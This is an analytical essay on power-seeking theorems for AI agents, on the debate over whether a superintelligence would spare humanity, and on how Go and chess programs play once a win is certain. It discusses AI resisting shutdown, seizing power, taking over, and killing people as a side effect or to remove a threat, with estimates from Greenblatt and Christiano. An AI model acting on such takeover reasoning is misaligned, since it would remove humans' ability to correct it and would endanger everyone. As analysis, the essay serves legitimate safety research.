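Changing the threshold doesn't change that average. With a threshold of 3, the robot is a maximiser and takes the cherry in two of the six cases. With a threshold of 1, it accepts any fruit and takes the cherry a third of the time in each case. The robot distinguishes the fruits only by their utilities, so each fruit has the same average chance of being taken. If there were one outcome on the near side of the fork and 999 on the far side, the robot would stay on the near side one time in a thousand on average, whatever its threshold.

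This counts against the indifference argument. When the goal is known, we don't need the relabelling to show it. If m outcomes are good enough and k of them require power, an agent that picks one at random will seek power with probability k/m. Suppose the system with one car to paint knows a thousand acceptable ways for the world to turn out, and 990 of them require it to control a paint company first. It has a 99% chance of taking over a paint company, even though it doesn't want one. Under Premise 3, the system has no reason to rank the means, so it has no reason to avoid those 990 outcomes.

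The result changes if the robot prefers the easier option. Suppose the cherry is closer, and the robot takes it whenever it is good enough. The robot then takes the cherry in two of the six cases with a threshold of 3, in four with a threshold of 2, and in all six with a threshold of 1. The theorem no longer applies, because the robot now considers something besides the utilities. In the larger example, if half the outcomes were good enough, this robot would stay on the near side half the time instead of one time in a thousand. So a low threshold can keep an agent from seeking power, but only if the agent also has some reason to prefer means that don't require power.

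### Random moves and random destinations

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. The first driver ends up in a ditch, while the second has to stay on the road, buy petrol and read the signs. Machines that behave randomly are like the first driver, so the fact that they don't take over anything doesn't show that the argument proves too much.

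The same difference appears in Pac-Man. If half the moves at each junction are fatal, a player who moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty junctions. But a skilled player who picks an end state at random and heads for it will usually pick one beyond those twenty junctions, so it avoids the ghosts all the way there, even though it had no preference for staying alive when it picked.

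Turner and Tadepalli work through a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that picks its first move at random will choose one of the other four 80% of the time. If an agent instead picks at random what the screen will show after a thousand steps, and can bring that about, it will almost always leave the first room, because far more screen images are possible outside it.

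A system too weak to reach the outcomes that need power has no reason to seek it. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not send it elsewhere. Later algorithms that explore better can learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another, depending on which is rewarded more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, which would make power-seeking more common as systems improve.

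The indifference argument is about an agent at the capable end of this range, which can carry out whichever plan it picks. But the agent need not pick evenly among the sufficient plans. If Simon's satisficer begins its search with the spray can, it may never consider the 990 plans that involve the paint company. The theorem shows that picking evenly among outcomes is dangerous when most of them need power, but not that a real satisficer would pick that way.

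### When power is a detour

Even an optimal agent doesn't always move towards the state with the most options. In one of Turner's examples, a school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. A trade-school graduate can still go to college, so trade school keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two. If the value of each career is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so trade school gives more power.

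But for two-thirds of goals, the best career requires college, and the quickest way to it is to go to college straight away. Trade school is the better first step for only the remaining third. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a small formal environment with the same four numbers to prove the general point that more power does not imply a greater chance of being optimal.

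The theorem about forks doesn't cover this case, because the careers you can reach from college can also be reached from trade school. Turner and colleagues think that true forks, where each choice rules out everything the other could lead to, are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

The school-leaver skips trade school only to save time. Suppose they don't mind delay and the extra years of study have no other drawback. Then going to trade school first is at least as good as going straight to college for every possible goal, and strictly better for a third of them. If they break ties at random, they start with trade school two times out of three, the reverse of the earlier result. The indifference argument assumes an agent that is in no hurry, and such an agent loses a good reason to avoid detours that would give it more power.

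The discount factor has the same effect at a fork. Suppose a robot can let people switch it off, or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, in any of which it can stay for good. The "off" state, the corridor and the rooms each have an independent reward that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Being switched off is the better choice when

reward for "off" > (1 − γ) × reward for the corridor + γ × reward for the best room.

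The best of nine rooms is worth 0.9 on average and the corridor 0.5, so this happens with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ.

| Discount factor | Chance that being switched off is optimal |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 10.4% |
| approaching 1 | 10% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next step, so it gains nothing from the rooms beyond the corridor. A patient agent gives them almost full weight. Turner and colleagues prove their broad result about shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the patient extreme. They only conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Real systems might not be that patient. But in these models patience makes power more attractive, although people often cite it as a reason to expect a superintelligent system to be relaxed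 about its work.

### Biases without guarantees

Philosophers have questioned how much follows from these results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks what she is likely to do. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, since pursuing something takes time and can fail. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. If we know nothing about them, we can't assume that she would be willing to interrupt her work, such as calculating the digits of π, to seize more computers.

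The same point counts against premise 2 of the indifference argument, because assuming that Sia cares only about her goal is also a strong assumption about what she wants.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires favour each action equally often. With three or more actions, or a series of choices, three biases appear:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three actions, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
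- In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later.

The third bias is very close to the theorem about forks. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take the prize on offer each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, the first prize has a 10% chance of being the one she wants most, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day.

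Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random she will probably play. This is a good reason not to equate "more choices" with "staying alive", but the example depends on the safe option leaving her nothing further to choose. If the safe option left her a lifetime of further choices, playing would risk all of them to gain one more.

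Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict a particular disaster, such as human extinction. It is a weaker objection to using them to predict a step that many plans share. The robot with 999 outcomes on the far side of a fork is unlikely to choose any particular one, but very likely to cross to that side. It is hard to say which real actions are like crossing to that side. Gallow points out that a world without people might well give Sia fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on her.

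Gallow also gives a case where gathering resources is plainly irrational. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind or hoarding materials would only delay the delivery. The case depends on "as soon as possible", because without a penalty for delay, any preparation that made delivery slightly more certain would be worthwhile.

### Which kind of power?

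Power is also harder to rank than the fork suggests. Tarsney looks at the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. On the simplest of his four definitions, an agent gains power when it keeps all its old lotteries and gets new ones. He proves that a maximiser with random final goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of lotteries. If the new set extends the old one in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

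But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which option gives the agent more power?

| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
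| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first option because it mainly wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose.

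An agent with a capped goal is usually easy to please. It considers nearly every future with a pink car as good as any other, so it has little use for the power to bring about one particular future. It would value the power to prevent the few futures in which something happens to the car, or in which someone switches the agent off before it has finished. Such an agent would therefore more naturally post the guards from the earlier example than make the thousand extra cars.

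Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every maximiser ranks absolute power at least as high as any other situation, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If there are many rivals, none of them can get close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may predict very little.

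How much risk an agent would take to gain absolute power depends on how likely it is to reach its goal without it. Suppose absolute power would guarantee the pink car and a failed attempt to gain it would mean no car. A maximiser that already has a 99.9% chance of getting the car would accept at most a 0.1% risk of failure, while one with a 20% chance would accept up to 80%. The indifference argument is right that an agent nearly sure to succeed has little to gain from more power. But this is much less reassuring if the agent is so capable that its attempt to gain power would almost certainly succeed.

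One agent can also have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal.

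### Do relabelled goals say anything about trained ones?

Thorstad makes the most direct attack on the theorems. He accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which the risk argument has to establish. His first objection is that avoiding shutdown would make an agent already bent on taking over hard to stop, but doesn't show that agents would want to take over. Power in Turner's sense is only a good position for achieving one's goals, and an agent could use it for something harmless, such as saving whales.

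This objection seems right about what Turner and colleagues proved. They only conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from people. However, an agent that resists shutdown would be a serious problem even if it had no wish to rule anyone, because shutdown is how people would correct its other mistakes.

Thorstad's second objection is to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Once the agent enters, it can move freely between those states but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad argues that either this trick would solve the problem of power-seeking, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states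 as much the same, in which case we can't learn much by counting states.

The second answer is surely right, and it also affects the calculation for satisficers. Suppose we describe the world so that one sufficient outcome uses the spray can and 999 need the paint company. An agent that picks among them uniformly at random has a 99.9% chance of seeking power. If we then divide the spray-can outcome into a thousand, one for each can the agent could buy, the chance falls to just under 50%, although nothing about the world or the agent's abilities has changed. The fraction k/m is therefore meaningful only if the agent's own way of generating options determines what counts as one option, so predicting what a real satisficer would do requires studying how it searches.

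Turner's side can still partly answer this. An agent may care about differences between outcomes that require power, such as how much of something it gets or how long it lasts, and probably won't care how many sheep it has counted. A useful count would include only differences that the agent's goal might depend on. But choosing those differences requires some knowledge of the goal, and the relabelling argument was supposed to work without any.

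His third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were relabelled. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more relabellings that favour a crime. But these possible relabellings don't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Relabelling matters only if the process that formed his values could easily have produced the relabelled ones.

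Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. Their definition counts every relabelling equally, but they note that some may be much more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to write down a version that doesn't reward power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli apply the argument to the training process. If changing the reward reliably changes what the trained agent brings about, then in the situations the theorem covers, most settings of the reward will train agents that seek power. General-purpose training has to be flexible in this way to be useful. But designers don't choose a setting at random, so "most settings" could still refer to settings that nobody would ever use.

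The goal an agent learns can also differ from the reward used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network during training without guaranteeing that the trained system will pursue reward in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and learned to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. No one could have predicted this by relabelling the rewards for chests. The agent came to value keys because they had helped it open chests, and training had rarely separated the two.

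Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as systems train on wider experience, and thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. This is the weakest part of his case, because it infers what a system wants from what it understands. A con man may understand his victim's wishes very well without caring about them. Understanding makes it possible to train a system to care about people, but that training may fail.

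The relabelling theorems are therefore very weak evidence about which goals training produces, but better evidence about how dangerous a goal would be if we chose it without regard to power. To forecast a real system's behaviour, we would need to know which goals its training could plausibly have given it, and how many of those make power useful. Training might give the system with one car to paint the goal that the car is pink when its owner inspects it, or the goal that the car stays pink. The system would look equally good at the inspection with either goal. With the first it would have little use for power afterwards, but with the second it would have a reason to guard the car for as long as the car exists.

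## How much sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence

A superintelligence with a use for power would not have to take it from us. Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so people often argue that the system could get everything it wanted elsewhere and would leave humanity alone. This is the indifference argument applied to places instead of plans. If the system can do just as well without Earth, it has no reason to touch it.

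In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that it can't do quite as well. Suppose the system builds a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures all its light. Earth freezes unless the builder leaves a gap. For a planet of radius R at distance d from the Sun, the gap lets out this share of the light:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)².

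Earth's radius is about 6,400 km and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million km, so Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but his wealth alone won't lead him to do it.

Keeping people alive need not take even that much. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. As a share of Arnault's fortune, that is a thirtieth of a cent. This figure leaves out heating, farming and everything else people do. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts in total, which would still be only half a cent.

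If an agent always has a use for more energy and doesn't value anything on Earth, a shell with a gap is slightly worse for it than a shell without one. The two options don't tie, so premise 3 of the indifference argument is false. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They think an AI would not spare the 800 gigawatts unless it preferred that to everything else it could do with them, much as people don't spare the sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed. The size of the solar system would matter very little even to an AI that wanted people to live, because a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough to sustain them.

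This reasoning is sound, but it assumes an agent that wants all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky responds that lazy AI is less profitable, so if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. This argument wouldn't apply to a system deliberately built to stop at "good enough".

Even if humanity could trade with a superintelligence, its work might be worth less than the sunlight it uses. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trading cuts the work from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But this assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't show that people would produce more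 with their sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay.

Readers pointed out that Arnault gives large sums to charity. He could not give $77 to everyone, since that would take over $600 billion, but a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. Others replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that an AI would too. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would care about people, and how high a priority they would have to be for it to spare them.

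### How long sparing people would take

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them, partly for the energy in living things. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, then in less than a thousandth of a second the Sun puts out as much energy as the whole biosphere holds. But an AI could burn the biosphere before it had built anything around the Sun, and that head start might let its probes reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

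Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. Christiano thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because building as fast as it can would wreck the climate, and it would have to go a little slower to keep Earth livable. Ryan Greenblatt made similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

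| Estimate | Delay | Share of resources lost | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | nearer a month than a year | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | The AI keeps Earth livable; the delay depends on how quickly AI advances |
| Greenblatt, people kept alive | probably under a month, very likely under a year | well under 1 in a billion | AIs already hold all the power and count what they get over the very long run |
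| Greenblatt, people kept only as uploads | not given | about 1 in a trillion, perhaps less | Computers run copies of people's minds; the biosphere may be gone |

Christiano adds that on the views common at MIRI, which he finds implausible, the delay would be more like hours or days, presumably because MIRI expects AI to advance so fast. That speed works against Soares's argument, since the faster an AI can rebuild the solar system, the less time it loses by working around us.

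### The cost of cosmic delay

An agent that wants as many galaxies as possible loses some by waiting, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying them beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so each year the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume, or about three galaxies.

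The physics behind this is fairly standard. Like Ord, the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. The encyclopedia also notes that the boundary exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. If cosmologists are wrong about that, waiting might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach.

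At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range and below Greenblatt's limit. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%, and one of 50 million years would lose 1%.

Ord compares this with the value of acting safely. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by just one part in 5 billion. This counts against the claim that a superintelligence would take the quickest route. Even the agent with the most to lose from waiting, in absolute terms, should wait a thousand years to improve its odds by one part in 5 million. But if it thinks people lower its odds by even that much, it has an equally strong reason to reduce the threat they pose.

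### How much concern would be enough

Since the delay loses such a small share, Christiano thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI would care about people even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts anyone can be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

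Even a tiny share of everything an AI could gain is a lot. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If an AI values each additional galaxy equally, a month's delay to spare people loses it about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars, and it will spare them only if it values them more than that.

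Another reader, commenting on Greenblatt's notes, imagined an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to spare people, but it would accept a delay of at most about 14 minutes. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion points, which it could make up with eight million stars. If three galaxies of 100 billion stars each pass out of reach every year, it loses about 9,500 stars for every second of delay, or eight million in about 14 minutes.

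The result is very different if each extra galaxy matters less than the last. Suppose the value the AI places on its galaxies rises with the logarithm of their number. Losing one part in 60 billion then lowers that value by the same tiny amount whether the AI has a thousand galaxies or ten billion, and a slight concern for people can outweigh the loss. With a capped goal, the lost galaxies matter even less.

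Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they are. He thinks this way of caring is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy. The reader answered that this describes people well but not a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning. It's hard to say who is right without knowing how a trained system's concern for people would change as it became vastly richer.

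Greenblatt also lists cases in which slight concern wouldn't be enough:

- The AI is impatient. With a discount factor of 0.999 per month, a month's delay reduces the value of everything by a thousandth, which is 60 million times as much as the lost galaxies. Patience makes power more useful, as the theorems on power-seeking show, but it also makes people much cheaper to spare.
- Several AIs are racing each other. A few days' delay hardly affects what they get in total, but it could give one of them's share to another.
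- The AI never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even when doing so would be cheap.

He notes that impatient AIs would also have less interest in taking over, and more in accepting a deal.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because another civilisation, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. The reader with the points system put it at 10–15% at most. They roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but disagree about what training would produce and what aliens would want.

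Even an AI with some concern for people might not leave them as they are. Greenblatt thinks it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but that it might then build an improved imitation of them, which he wouldn't count as sparing humanity.

### When taking over is a poor route

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI is already in a position to take everything. Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that many goals would lead an AI to seek that position. For example, she wants some good romance, and controlling the universe might help, but trying to take it over would be a terrible way to find romance. She asks how much easier a takeover would have to be for an AI before it went from laughable to obviously the best move. She imagines AIs that try to maximise Amazon's market share, within broad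 legality, and never find that murdering everyone is the best strategy. The legal limit is part of the reason, because it rules out certain means whether or not they would succeed.

The answer to her question depends on the agent. The table uses made-up numbers. The score is the chance of success for an agent that wants one pink car, and the expected share of all the cars it could ever make for an agent that wants as many pink cars as possible. A failed takeover scores zero.

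| Agent and goal | Score without a takeover | Score from trying one now | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, one pink car | 0.96 | 0.000001 | no takeover |
| Weak, as many as possible | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | takeover |
| Strong, one pink car | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | takeover, by 0.00009 |
| Strong, as many as possible | 0.01 | 0.99999 | takeover, by a wide margin |

Grace is clearly right about the weak agent with one car to paint. The case of the strong agent with one car is much less clear. It gains so little from a takeover that any drawback worth more to it than about a ten-thousandth of the car would deter it. A modest dislike of effort or a little concern for the people in the way would be enough. A deadline would also discourage a takeover. As Grace says, someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't stop to gather resources. But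 if the agent has no deadline and sees no drawback, it takes over the world for one car.

Her objection fails for a strong agent with an open-ended goal, unless something else it values holds it back. Even the weak agent with an open-ended goal does better by gambling than by sticking to its paint shop. Waiting would be better still. If it could have an even chance of success in ten years, the delay would reduce the number of cars it could make by only about two parts in a billion. While it waited, it might behave exactly like an agent with no interest in power.

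### Killing by accident and killing to remove a threat

Knowing how much an AI would lose from delay helps predict whether it would kill people as a side effect of growth, but is much less useful for predicting whether it would kill them because they were dangerous to it.

Soares argues that killing people would probably be easier than watching them all to make sure they never built a rival. If leaving people alive gave an AI a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, that risk would be 60,000 times as bad for it as a month's delay. An AI that cared about people just enough to accept the delay would not accept the risk.

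Christiano thinks humanity would pose a negligible risk to a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with most of Christiano's comment and added that several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

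Attacking people would also be risky for an AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no good reason to, because even small losses would outweigh the benefits. Likewise, an AI that killed people would have to overcome their resistance, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Others replied that advanced nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) would let an AI kill people with almost no effort or risk. The commenter expected people to have better defences by then. If attacking people added even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, that risk would outweigh the benefit of saving a month.

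The danger from this motive is probably greatest when an AI is only slightly ahead of humanity. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks such an AI would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and would have good reason to kill nearly everyone once it had enough robots to manage alone. Greenblatt is less sure, because human coups often involve surprisingly little killing, and an AI that attacked early might provoke a much stronger response than one that built up control slowly. An AI only slightly ahead might also need human allies for a while.

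In what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Greenblatt estimates how likely misaligned AIs are to kill people in each of three ways if they take over. He puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. If growth doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds perhaps an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people dead. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance that nobody survives.

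Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought these deaths were more likely to come from conflict, either among AIs or between humans and a weak AI, than from an AI that had no concern for people and used up their resources.

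## How Go and chess programs play once a win is certain

Nobody can check these estimates against a real superintelligence, but board games offer a smaller test. The best programs plan far better than people do, and we know exactly what their objective is. Stockfish's developers say version 18 of their chess program is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. AlphaGo and its successors, from the AI company DeepMind, overtook the best human Go players about a decade ago. These games also produce the situation the indifference argument describes, because many moves may win late in a one-sided game.

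### Why a winning Go program gives points away

At the end of a game of Go, each player scores one point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a bonus, usually 7.5 points. The player with more points wins, even if the lead is only half a point.

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successors learned only by playing against themselves. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Training brings the estimates closer to the actual results, but it records only wins and losses, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

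Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a formula that shows what follows from this. If a player expects to finish a points ahead, the chance of winning is roughly

1/(1 + e^(−βa)),

where β is larger when the game is more settled. Suppose β is 0.5. In a level game, a move that gives away five points cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 8%. If the player is 20 points ahead, the same mistake cuts it from 99.995% to 99.945%. The program still has a reason to avoid the mistake, but such a small difference can easily disappear among the errors in its own estimates. Once the result is beyond doubt, all the winning moves tie.

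AlphaGo often won by a small margin, and Morandin and colleagues point to endgame moves that were plainly not the best. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight cited the professional player Michael Redmond, who has commented on games that AlphaGo played against itself. In those games, the winning side might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves to go, then give up points until it won by only half a point. The reader argued that these late concessions didn't make the win any safer. Some of AlphaGo's other concessions may have done so, since a player who is ahead can sensibly give up points to keep the position simple.

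A small margin is therefore poor evidence of a close contest. On a small 9×9 board, SAI, a program trained in a similar way, beat Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points. It was playing only to win, and its evaluations suggest that it was giving points away from move 20. It then beat him twice more while giving him handicaps of two and then four points. He won with a six-point handicap, but SAI won the next game with the same handicap and the colours reversed.

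A program that ignores its winning margin can still win by more than it needs to. When the Go program SAI played only to win, it beat its weakest test opponent by an average of 17.4 points as Black and 7.5 as White, counting only the games it won, though half a point would have been enough. Good moves often produce a bigger lead than a win requires, and nothing in the objective rewards giving up the extra points.

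### Slow wins and lost wins in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that applies the same method to chess. Chess has no points to give away, so the indifference affected how long games lasted. Users complained that Leela "shuffled" in won endings, moving its pieces around without progressing toward checkmate. One of them posted a game from June 2020 in which Leela had an overwhelming position by move 30 but took more than 180 more moves to reach checkmate. When he had Stockfish play both sides from move 31, the game reached checkmate on move 52.

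Leela's slow wins at chess are a counterexample to the claim that a capable agent takes the shortest route to its goal. One user thought there was nothing to fix, because a slow win scores the same as a quick one. If tournaments awarded 1.1 points for a win in 90 moves and 1.2 for a win in 80, he wrote, Leela would learn to mate sooner. Another user objected that a hundred pointless moves give the opponent a hundred chances to find a draw. This is a good objection, because slow and quick wins are equally good only if the program never makes a mistake. A third user attributed the slow wins to shallow search. Deeper search would probably find more of the quick mates, but even a program that could see every mate would gain nothing by choosing a quick one.

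In a 2020 thread on Leela's forum, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, one contributor thought the results were already good and "the games are just ugly". *On the Road to Perfection?*, by Haque, Wei and Müller, tests the results by comparing Leela's moves with endgame tablebases, which list the outcome under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. It counts a move as a mistake only if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the mistakes of a strong version of Leela in endings with four pieces, including the two kings.

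| Ending | Positions tested | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with a short search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

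With a search of 400 simulations per move, Leela made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. It made none in three-piece endings.

The study counted moves that threw away a win or a draw, but not moves that only delayed a win. Haque and colleagues leave those to future work, along with how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Under that rule, a program can play fifty moves in a row that are correct by the study's measure and still fail to win. With a king and rook against a bare king, Leela could have moved the rook back and forth indefinitely without making a mistake by this measure, like the agent that circles forever because it can always leave later.

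*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) applied the same definition of a mistake to endings with up to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and Leela's in 1.32%. A short search greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

Leela Chess Zero sometimes lost won games because it gave up material to make the win look certain. The project's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version that could consult the tablebases only for positions just after a capture or a pawn move. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, it might simply give material away to reach a six-piece position that the tablebases listed as won. It counted that position as a 100% chance of winning, and its objective placed no value on material,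 so it gave up pieces to gain one percentage point. But it then had to win the new position without the tablebases' help, which could be much harder, and it was not rare for it to draw or lose.

### Adding the score to the objective

Rewarding a Go program for its score instead of for winning is the obvious fix, but it makes the program weaker. An earlier paper by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, also titled *SAI*, explains why. Suppose one move gives a 20% chance of winning by 50 points and an 80% chance of losing by 5, while another wins by half a point for certain. The first move is worth six points on average, so a program that maximised its average score would choose it and give up a certain win.

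SAI keeps the chance of winning as its objective but changes the game it imagines it is playing. When it is 20 points ahead, it can judge its moves as if the opponent had a 20-point bonus. The game then looks level, and a five-point slip once again cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 8%. A milder setting averages the chance of winning over every bonus from zero to 20. Morandin and colleagues tried several settings with three strong versions of the program, playing 400 games for each setting. These are the average results with White against the weakest opponent:

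| How SAI judges its moves | Games won | Average margin when it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the real chance of winning | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| By the average from the real score to a level game | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| By the same average, but only when ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 points |
| Always as if the game were level | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The milder setting more than doubled the margin and hardly affected the number of wins. At the greediest setting, the program quadrupled the margin but lost nearly a fifth of the games. Playing Black against a copy of itself, SAI won 30% of games when it played only to win and 0.5% when it always treated the game as level. So a program that tries to win by more than it needs to can lose more games, especially against a strong opponent.

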